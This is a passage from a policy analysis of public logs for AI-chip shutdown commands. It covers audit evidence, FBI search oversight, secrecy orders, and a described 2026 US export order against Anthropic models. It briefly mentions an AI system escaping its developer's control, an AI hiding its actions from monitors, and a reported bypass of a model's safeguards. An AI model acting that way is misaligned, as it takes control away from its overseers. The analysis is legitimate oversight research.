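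However, each helper's estimate of *q* depends on what they expect the other helpers to do. Even with a log, helping is worth +4 if everyone expects the rest to obey and so puts the chance of success at 90%, but −36 if everyone expects the rest to refuse and puts it at 20%. The same people could therefore reasonably help or refuse after reading the same log entries.

Publishing an order can lead people to refuse it when private knowledge of it would not. Suppose every engineer at a chip maker privately hears a rumor about owner 7. Each may disapprove, but none knows whether the others have heard it, so each has reason to keep quiet. Once the order is in a public log and on the news, each engineer knows that the others know, and any of them can propose a joint refusal without first revealing a secret.

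Publicity could also help the culprit. If the authority openly disables owner 7's chips and faces no consequences for a month, the other 19 owners may conclude that resistance is useless and start trying to please the authority.

### Audits of village roads

The best experiment on whether the prospect of review changes officials' behavior is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007). It studied 608 villages in rural Java, Indonesia, each about to build a road with public money, typically around $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the money had been awarded but before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

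To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also checked local prices and asked workers what they had been paid. The missing share of reported spending on the main items was 27.7% in ordinary villages and 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and one way of analyzing the data shrinks it to 4.8 points. The evidence is stronger when smaller works such as drains and retaining walls are included.

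The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the effect. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already been audited once did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. This is encouraging for a log, since the authority would know before sending an order that people would read it.

But nearly a fifth of the money went missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures that would not support a prosecution. In the model's terms, *d* was close to 1 but *s* was still low. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending would fall to about 6% in those villages. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors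 did not check. Similarly, an authority that had to publish its shutdowns might close cloud accounts instead.

Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40% and people talked more openly about corruption, but total theft hardly fell. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, but not theft of materials, probably because workers cared about their own pay, while the loss of materials was shared by the whole village and no one villager had much reason to act. The comment forms helped only where schools, rather than the village government, handed them out.

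Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing joint resistance, and its result is discouraging. Owner 7 will check its own orders as carefully as a worker checks their pay. But the pattern across all 20 owners, like the gravel, is likely to get less scrutiny, which strengthens the case for paid monitors.

### Audits of Brazilian towns

Brazil has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery since 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited group, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Because both groups faced the same lottery, the 8% measures the effect of having been audited, beyond any effect of the risk of an audit.

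According to the working version of the study, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each town, and the government put their reports online and sent them to prosecutors, police and courts. The researchers estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption and that elections mattered much less. In places with local media, each additional audit of a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. Since all the reports were online, local radio stations and newspapers seem to have mattered a good deal in spreading the news. A log that only specialists read might have less effect than one that reporters are assigned to cover.

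In the study's simulations of stronger measures, a 10% increase in legal costs reduces corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduces it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again.

Audits had less effect on the people working under the mayors. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in the same program and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This was so even though the audits helped remove corrupt politicians and the bureaucrats faced potentially severe penalties. The finding counts against the hope that a log would deter helpers more than leaders, although a log entry that names one official is more specific than an audit of a whole town hall.

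### Emails to hospital staff

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) found a much larger effect at a large academic medical center, where staff can easily look up the records of a neighbor or a colleague. The study followed 444 employees whom the center's monitoring system had caught opening records without authorization in the first seven months of 2018. The center emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had noticed, and sent nothing to the other 225.

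Only four of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the deterrent was the knowledge that somebody was watching, along with whatever staff imagined might follow. The title page calls the trial nonrandomized, although the text describes the choice of whom to warn as random. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

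The emails were private, so the trial is evidence about detection more than publication. The temptation was also easy to resist. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before, which suggests curiosity about one particular person. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey with 303 responses from a Taiwanese medical center, found that the certainty and severity of penalties both predicted whether staff intended to follow the rules, but intentions are weaker evidence than behavior.

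### FBI searches for Americans

The FBI's use of surveillance data is a better comparison, because the FBI is powerful and works mostly in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The agencies also collect messages to and from Americans in the process, and FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number if they have specific grounds to expect the search to find foreign intelligence.

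Many searches had no such grounds. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and for members of Congress. Justice Department lawyers had noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the court that supervises the program ruled that the FBI's procedures, as carried out, violated the statute and the Constitution. In 2019 the FBI began requiring a written reason for each search about an American, but staff could pick one from a menu, and the violations continued. In September 2021 the court still called the problems "substantial and persistent".

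Larger changes followed. The table takes its yearly totals from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's report and its 2025 figure from The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year*.

| 12 months to November | FBI searches about Americans | Main change during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches skip Section 702 data unless the user asks for it; lawyers approve large batches |
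| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Prior approval and a later audit for every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI switches off a search tool that had kept no proper record |

One large cyber investigation inflated the 2021 total, but the number of searches still fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard dropped from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and below 1% in the year after April 2024. Even at the lower 2022 rate, the FBI made more than 8,000 improper searches that year, according to CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a brief from a civil liberties group.

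Fear of punishment probably explains only part of the improvement. The sharpest drop came right after the FBI changed its software to exclude Section 702 data from searches by default, and the court could see no other explanation for the drop. The change made the violation harder to commit, and this is a good argument for having the chip check the log instead of relying on officials to remember to do it.

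Penalties frightened FBI employees, who talked of "FISA jail" even though the bureau found negligence in just six of the more than 800 possible violations it ruled on between June 2023 and November 2024. Some witnesses worried that agents were now avoiding searches they should make. Officials who had to put their names to every chip shutdown might similarly hesitate when they should quickly stop a dangerous project.

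Publication deserves less credit than review. Government lawyers and judges working in secret spotted the violations first, and the public learned of them later from redacted court opinions. The publicity then helped persuade Congress to write many of the changes into law in 2024. The large fall in searches came more than three years after the court's 2018 ruling, and a delay that long would be far too slow for a company whose chips are off.

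The recent totals are also incomplete. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that FBI staff used a filter to pick out people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI did not count this as searching, so it neither logged nor audited these searches. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI did not disable it until early 2025. The article comes from advocates of a warrant requirement, who have a reason to stress the gap, but the Justice Department itself has told the court that it lacks the historical data to check those searches. A high compliance rate means little when an unknown number of searches went unlogged, and a command log that covers only some of the ways to disable a chip would have the same weakness.

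Official summaries can also mislead. In its 2026 transparency release, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, said that FBI searches had "increased slightly." They had risen about 34%, from 5,518 to 7,413. Readers could check that description only because they had the numbers, which is a reason to publish every order instead of an annual summary.

### From petty wrongdoing to a bid for power

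Supporters of a log can point out that review changed behavior in all of these places, including villages where prosecution was rare and a hospital that had not yet punished anyone. A seizure needs the cooperation of many people who, like a village official or an FBI analyst, have careers to lose and little to gain. If a third of them refused, or merely asked for written instructions, the culprit might lose a week, and publication would let opponents use that week to respond. The log also costs little to run, so it would be worth having even if it prevented only a small share of attempts.

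A skeptic would answer that none of the wrongdoers in these studies could take over the body that checked them. A village head, for example, could not abolish the national audit agency. In the model, a seizure differs because *s* falls as *q* rises, and none of the studies covers a case where that happens. An average reduction of 30% is also a success for road theft, but would leave most of the risk of a seizure in place. And the people most likely to attempt a seizure are unusual, so the behavior of typical officials may not predict theirs.

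Repetition also affects deterrence. Brazilian mayors learned from their own audits and their neighbors', and the hospital staff got a warning after their first offense, but a seizure may happen only once. The authority could still build some fear of detection by letting outside testers attempt improper orders and publishing how quickly monitors caught them.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a log would discourage opportunists, reluctant helpers and the gradual misuse of shutdown powers against a few disfavored owners. It gives very little reason to expect a log alone to stop a leader who already controls the police and the courts. Against such a leader, a log would be useful for giving early warning and helping people refuse together, though there is little evidence for either.

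### What later review needs

A reviewer, such as a court or an independent board, needs to see the evidence the authority saw. If the authority disabled owner 7's chips because of secret intelligence about a dangerous training run, a reviewer without access to that intelligence can confirm only that the form was completed. The reviewer also needs records that the authority did not prepare. The Justice Department lawyers who check FBI searches work largely from logs that the FBI supplies and have no independent access to its systems, which may help explain how the filter went unnoticed. For chips, the reviewer could compare the public log with the chips' own record of the commands they carried out.

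A reviewer of chip shutdowns should also be able to question the official named in an order without needing that official's consent. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked to interview the FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, who had to approve the most sensitive searches. He declined, and the office chose not to try to compel him, mainly because he had held the post for only about a month of the period under review.

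Review deadlines need to match how quickly the harm accumulates. The 2024 law gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each search about an American. If owner 7's 40,000 chips were off for that long, the owner would lose about 173 million chip-hours. A 72-hour deadline would limit the loss to 2.9 million.

The reviewer must also be able to turn the chips back on. Otherwise, the authority could ignore a ruling in owner 7's favor and leave the chips disabled. The chips could accept release orders signed with the reviewer's own key, and the reviewer could issue temporary licenses if the authority withheld them. This key would be a new target for thieves, so it should work only for short periods and only to restore chips.

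Compensation keeps a wrongly targeted owner in business. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, losing 40,000 chips for two weeks would cost the owner about $27 million, before counting lost customers. If taxpayers fund the compensation, the official who gave the order may hardly notice. The Brazilian results suggest that personal legal consequences deter better, so an official who knowingly gave an unlawful order should face separate penalties. The owner should not have to wait for that case to end before being paid.

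### How reviewers lose their power

A president can disable a reviewer by removing its members, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that examines whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. The board published reports on Section 702 surveillance in 2014 and 2023, and Congress turned several of the 2023 recommendations into law the next year. The five-seat board needs three members for a quorum. In late January 2025, President Trump removed all three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum.

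Two of the removed members sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer. The removals were front-page news within days, but the president claimed a legal right to dismiss the members, and nobody with the power to reinstate them did so in time to make a difference. An authority could remove the people who review chip shutdowns just as openly.

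In 2026, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) issued another report on Section 702. It credited the approval rules with helping to reduce violations and described FBI auditing as more thorough. Those findings may well be right, and they fit most of the other evidence. But outsiders have less reason to trust a favorable report issued after the president removed the board members most likely to disagree with him.

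Review offices can also weaken without anyone being fired. The FBI's internal audit office never filled all its posts. During the inspector general's review, the office's national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 held up candidates. In March the staff learned that the office would move into another division and lose its senior post, and its head resigned in April. The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every search about an American was also set to expire by April 20, 2026.

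An expiry date can help if it applies to the power rather than to the review. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives legislators leverage over the agencies that use it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a three-year extension had seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the program while Pulte remained the choice, and the June 12 deadline passed. But the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reported that collection would not stop completely, so the deadline gave legislators less leverage than it appeared to.

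Chips could enforce such a deadline more strictly. Each disable or throttle order could lapse after 72 hours unless an independent court had signed a confirmation that the chips could check. An authority that dismissed the judges could then no longer keep anyone's chips off, whereas under ordinary review no one would be left to overturn its orders. It could still replace them with loyal judges, so the power to confirm orders should be shared among courts in several countries.

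Non-renewal needs the opposite rule, because a chip without a license stops by default. If any one of those courts could issue a two-week license, the authority would have to disable all of them to cut off owner 7. But a single mistaken or captured court could then keep a dangerous project running for two weeks, or longer if the chips accepted more than one such license in a row.

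## How secrecy orders in a security crisis could defeat the log

A government may be able to defeat the log without breaking its cryptography if it can lawfully order the people who run the log to keep quiet. Many governments can already classify documents, forbid a company to discuss an order, and compel businesses to help with an investigation. In a security crisis, they would probably want to apply the same powers to chip shutdowns, and some of their reasons would be good.

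### The case for secrecy

Suppose intelligence officers find a smuggler running 5,000 chips in a warehouse abroad. If the disable order appears in a public log an hour before it takes effect, the smuggler can unplug the chips, move them and warn other buyers. A hostile state with a dangerous training run could use that hour to copy the half-trained model to another site. This danger mostly ends when the chips stop, because the target then knows about the order. But police who want to arrest the rest of the smuggling ring may need the order to stay secret for several more weeks.

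Intelligence sources need protection for much longer. If only three people knew about the warehouse, a smuggler who saw an order against its chips in the log would know that one of them had talked. The smuggler could also test for informants by telling each suspect about a different batch of chips and watching which batch appeared in the log. Leaving out the reasons for the order wouldn't help, because the smuggler needs only the list of chips.

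The log would also be a partial inventory of the world's computing power. A rival military could use the register of active chips to estimate each owner's share and choose which data centers to sabotage. This danger would be constant, regardless of any particular order.

Sometimes the reason for a shutdown is dangerous to publish. If attackers can take over a type of chip through a flaw in its firmware, a log entry describing the flaw would help every attacker until owners had fixed it. For the same reason, security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days before they publish a flaw.

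Secrecy can also help governments avoid a war. In October 1962, President Kennedy kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for six days while the White House chose a response. The crisis ended partly because Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and both sides hid that promise from the public. A state that lost 100,000 chips to a remote command from another country might likewise find it easier to back down if its own citizens didn't know about the loss.

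Officials may also want secrecy to prevent panic, for example if they shut down a data center because an AI system had escaped its developer's control. This is probably the weakest reason for secrecy once the chips are off, since an unexplained outage can frighten people too.

| Reason for secrecy | Before the chips stop | While they are off | After the matter ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the target | Strong | Weak, unless arrests are pending | None |
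| Revealing a source | Strong | Strong | Strong, sometimes for decades |
| Exposing where chips are | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate while the chips stay in use |
| Publicizing a flaw | Strong | Strong until owners fix it | None |
| Inviting retaliation | Strong | Strong | Fades with time |
| Causing panic | Moderate | Weak | None |

Most of these reasons support hiding an order's details, or hiding the order for a limited time, but few support hiding its existence forever.

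But someone planning a covert seizure would give the same reasons for secrecy, and outsiders who can't see the evidence couldn't tell the difference. Even a narrow exemption would be enough to hide a seizure. If the authority issues 50 orders a year and may hide 10% of them, it can hide five, the number the culprit needed to shut down a fifth of the fleet in the earlier example.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

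The closest recent case involved AI models, not chips. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without an export license, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. (An export license is permission from the Commerce Department, unrelated to the licenses that chips would need.) The order applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable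 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The public learned of the order that evening because Anthropic announced it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By the next day, a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. But the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

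Commerce can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs an export license for a particular sale. According to Just Security, the department does this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and it doesn't publish the letters. The public sometimes learns of one from the recipient, as in August 2022, when NVIDIA told investors about a letter that restricted sales of its best AI chips. Even Congress has had trouble seeing them. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November* describes the chairman's repeated request for records that included these letters. A newer law requires reports to Congress on some export-license applications, but those reports are exempt from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025).

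Journalists and lawyers gave different accounts of why Lutnick had acted. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter, one of which concerns that same risk. The accounts probably differ because Lutnick named a general danger but gave no evidence for it. Anyone could have checked this quickly if the letter's text had been in a public log.

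The two sides also disagreed about the facts. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's position from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the company also said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

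The government had a fair reason to withhold a working method for bypassing the safeguards, at least until Anthropic had blocked it. That reason does not apply to the order itself, which its target had already announced.

### How the order ended

Reactions came quickly once the order was public. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15. Three days later, members of the House sent Lutnick a letter about this new use of export controls, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23 a customer sued, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the plaintiff as a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada.

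On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor made public in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Reddie (2026) quotes it at length in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He did not mention Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed. A government that restores access to only selected users gains some influence over those still waiting, so a log should record partial releases as carefully as shutdowns.

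The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. This time Lutnick announced the decision himself, in a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it had promised the government earlier access to powerful future models. The German broadcaster DW reports that Reuters saw a letter from Lutnick linking the decision to commitments by the company. Publicity may have hastened the decision, but the new filter and the commitments could also explain it.

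No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If the case had continued, a rule described by Global Compliance News would have let the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to Legion. Judges also differ on how far to defer to national-security claims. In a separate dispute over the Pentagon labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one federal judge found the measures unlawful, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But a divided appeals panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports.

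At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the June 12 letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler also said that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If a company complies to avoid receiving such a letter, there is nothing to log.

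Anthropic's case gives only limited reassurance that the public would learn of such an order. The company was willing and free to discuss it, and customers would have noticed the outage anyway. If Commerce had forbidden the company to discuss the order, customers would have seen two models disappear without explanation. Hardly anyone outside a single data center would have noticed an order that targeted only that site.

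A log of governance commands would not have recorded the June order, because the government sent nothing to any chip. It threatened a company with prosecution, and the company switched off its own product. An official could send owner 7 a similar letter, telling it to turn off its 40,000 chips and tell no one.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would make public

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government explicit power to order AI systems shut down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill covers AI systems, not chips, but regulators would have to consider throttling the computing power a system receives, among other measures. The details below come from the sponsor's text of July 13.

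The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need a court's approval.

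The company would have to notify each operator or user of the system about an order "to the extent practicable". For a chatbot with millions of users, this would be almost the same as publishing the order. But the company might reasonably say that it is impracticable to notify people who use the system through another firm's app. The notice also would not have to include the government's reasons.

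The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as a risk, even if the only risk is that the user will break the terms of service. Companies must notify users only of emergency orders. It is unclear whether the secretary could request a suspension without an emergency order. If so, the company would not have to tell its other users.

Congress would get a report that names the company, each action ordered and the finding behind it. But the report has no deadline, so a secretary could send it a year later without clearly breaking the law. Nothing requires anyone to publish it.

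An appeal would not pause the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would fail automatically, without written reasons. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. If the same timetable applied to chips, owner 7 could lose 6.7 million chip-hours before the secretary's deadline to answer.

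The Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws let people request government records, but the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit. This exemption would probably cover a company's confirmation that it had carried out an order. It doesn't cover the order itself, because the department writes it. A journalist who suspected that an order existed could therefore request it, although the department might refuse on other grounds, such as classification.

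The bill would not create a public register of orders or give them an expiry date. But it does not bar companies from disclosing orders, so a company could announce one, as Anthropic did. An amendment requiring the department to publish each order within a day would fix the largest gap without slowing a shutdown.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it.

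### India's duty to publish shutdown orders

In August 2019 the Indian authorities cut off the internet in Kashmir, and Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of a newspaper there, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court. The government at first claimed a right to keep the shutdown orders secret. It then gave the court some of them and said that producing the rest would be difficult. The court ordered the government to publish them.

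The court rejected that excuse in January 2020. It held in *Anuradha Bhasin* that governments must publish orders suspending the internet, so that the people affected can challenge them. It also barred indefinite suspensions and required regular reviews, but the judges did not restore the service themselves. Slow connections returned to parts of Kashmir later that month, but the authorities kept renewing the limits on speed, and 4G mobile service didn't return across the whole territory until February 2021.

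Compliance elsewhere was poor. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the ruling. Eleven of the 18 had not published their shutdown orders, though the court required it. A parliamentary committee had found in 2021 that the national government kept no central record of shutdowns.

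Indian telephone companies obeyed shutdown orders whether or not the state had published them, so officials could ignore the duty to publish. A chip that checked for publication before obeying would prevent this. Researchers could count India's unpublished shutdowns because thousands or millions of people lost service and local newspapers reported it. A secret order against one chip owner would leave much less evidence.

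### The American plan for cutting off cell phones

US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303, is a federal plan for shutting down cell phone service in an emergency, for example to stop someone from detonating a bomb by phone. In 2011, San Francisco's subway operator cut phone service in some stations to hinder a protest. The operator acted on its own, but the shutdown raised the question of what rules the federal government followed. In 2012, EPIC, an American privacy group, requested the text of SOP 303.

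The Department of Homeland Security withheld nearly all of the procedure, and EPIC sued. A district judge sided with EPIC in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the main ruling in February 2015. The appeals court accepted that publishing the procedure could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life, and that the government did not have to identify who would be at risk. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and most of the procedure stayed secret.

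The government mainly argued that a bomber who knew the procedure could pose as an official and get phone service restored. This would be a poor argument for keeping chip shutdowns secret, because a criminal who knows the rules still can't forge the authority's signature. The case concerned the general procedure, not a record of past shutdowns, so it doesn't settle whether the government could hide every individual order. But it suggests that American judges may accept a fairly general claim of danger.

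### Britain's secret order to Apple

Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to make encrypted customer backups available to investigators, including those of users outside Britain, according to press reports. British law forbids a company to reveal that it has received such an order. *The Washington Post* broke the story on February 7, citing people familiar with the matter. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain, without saying whether it had received an order.

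Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret. In April the tribunal refused, because it did not accept that revealing these facts would harm national security. It allowed the other details to stay private for the time being, and would not say whether the press reports were accurate.

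In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, reportedly under pressure from the United States. The *Financial Times* later reported a new order limited to British users. Foreign pressure seems to have achieved more than the tribunal had by then, but it could begin only because somebody leaked the story.

### What outsiders would still see

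How much a secrecy order hides depends on who receives it. The table assumes that chips obey only logged commands, that they require signatures from four of five witnesses, and that the authority must log every request and renewal.

| Legal tool | What it hides | What an outsider would still see |
|---|---|---|
| Gag on the chip owner | The owner's side of the story | The whole order, in the log |
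| Order to the log operator to withhold an entry | The target and the reasons | An entry that nobody can download |
| Classified exemption from logging | The whole order | The exemption, in the law and the chips' firmware |
| Compelled signatures from three witnesses and the log operator | The order, from everyone but its target | Nothing, until the target's copy gets out |
| Compelled signature from the chip maker | What the new firmware does | The new firmware's hash, if chips accept only logged firmware |
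| Private order to an owner to switch off its own chips, with a gag | The whole order | Possibly a drop in license requests |

A gag on the owner does little damage by itself, because readers can see the command in the log without the owner's help. The owner could not attach a public reply, but an unusual silence after a large shutdown might also attract attention.

Withholding an entry is more serious, but monitors could still count the missing entries. If they could download only 45 of the year's 50 orders, a legislature could ask about the other five. Under a classified exemption, the legislature would not know how many orders were missing. If the law must allow some secrecy, hiding an entry's text is therefore much safer than leaving out the entry, and a sealed entry would hide the text by design.

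A classified exemption would also require adding a rule to the chips' firmware for accepting certain orders without proof of publication. Anyone who inspected the firmware could find that rule, so owners would know that secret shutdowns were possible, though not whether any had happened. The rule would also be an obvious target for anyone who stole the authority's keys.

Governments have already tried to force companies to sign software or hand over their keys. In 2013 the FBI demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small American email service. Its owner eventually surrendered the keys and closed the company, but for some weeks he could not legally explain why. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. The courts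 never settled whether the government could force a company to sign software, so a chip maker should not count on winning such a case.

A witness could publish a weekly statement that it had received no secret order, and stop if it received one. Readers might then guess what had happened. But a court could punish the omission as a forbidden disclosure, and a frightened witness might keep publishing the statement anyway.

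### Witnesses in several countries

One government's secrecy orders are much less effective if the log depends on people in other countries. With five witnesses in five countries and a rule that four must sign, a split view would need the help of at least three governments. The witnesses should not have foreign owners, since a US court can pressure an American company that owns a Swedish one. They should also not all be in countries whose intelligence agencies work closely together.

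Foreign governments have a clear reason to take part. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the June order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the two models, and that a French presidential candidate warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before that order, the White House had told US security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable the AI systems they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. With a shared log, other governments would know when AI systems they depend on were disabled, but their approval still wouldn't be required.

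However, witnesses in rival countries could also obstruct legitimate orders. If four of five witnesses must sign, any two governments can block a shutdown by telling their witnesses to refuse. Two states that profit from chip smuggling might do that. More witnesses would ease the problem. If seven of nine must sign, three witnesses have to refuse to block an order, and five have to be corrupt to create a split view.

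A second log operator abroad would make it harder to withhold the text of an order. If chips accepted only commands that appeared in both logs, both governments would have to suppress the entry. But an outage of either log would delay a shutdown. If each log were available 99% of the time and failed independently, at least one would be down for about 174 hours a year. The authority could make such delays rarer by choosing any two of three approved logs, provided all three were in different countries.

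### Chips that obey only published commands

If chips reject any command without proof of publication, an authority that stopped the log operator from adding an entry would only make its own command fail. This is the best protection against secret commands because it doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to defy a secrecy order.

The government's strongest objection is that a warning in the hour before a shutdown could ruin the operation. Having chips obey at once would avoid this, but then nobody would have time to stop an unlawful order. An honest authority therefore has the best reason to resist the same waiting period that helps most against a sudden seizure. One compromise might be to let small orders take effect at once and delay any order covering more than, say, 1% of the fleet. The authority could split a large order into small ones, so the limit would have to apply to the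 total over several weeks. A chip can't calculate that total by itself, but the witnesses could if the design had them read the entries.

Refusing unpublished commands would not stop the private letter to owner 7 from working, because the owner would switch off its own chips, which needs no command. Its license requests might fall, since chips that are off don't use up their licenses, but the drop would look like a business decision.

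The law could deal with such letters by making an order invalid until it is published in the log. Owner 7 could then lawfully ignore any unpublished order to stop its chips. American law already has a weaker version of this idea. The government generally can't enforce certain rules that it was supposed to publish and didn't, except against people who actually knew the rules' terms. A law for chip shutdowns would have to leave out that exception, since a secret letter tells its recipient exactly what to do. Such a law would help an owner with good lawyers and independent courts, but it would do little for one who expected soldiers to enforce the order.

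### Exemptions that expire

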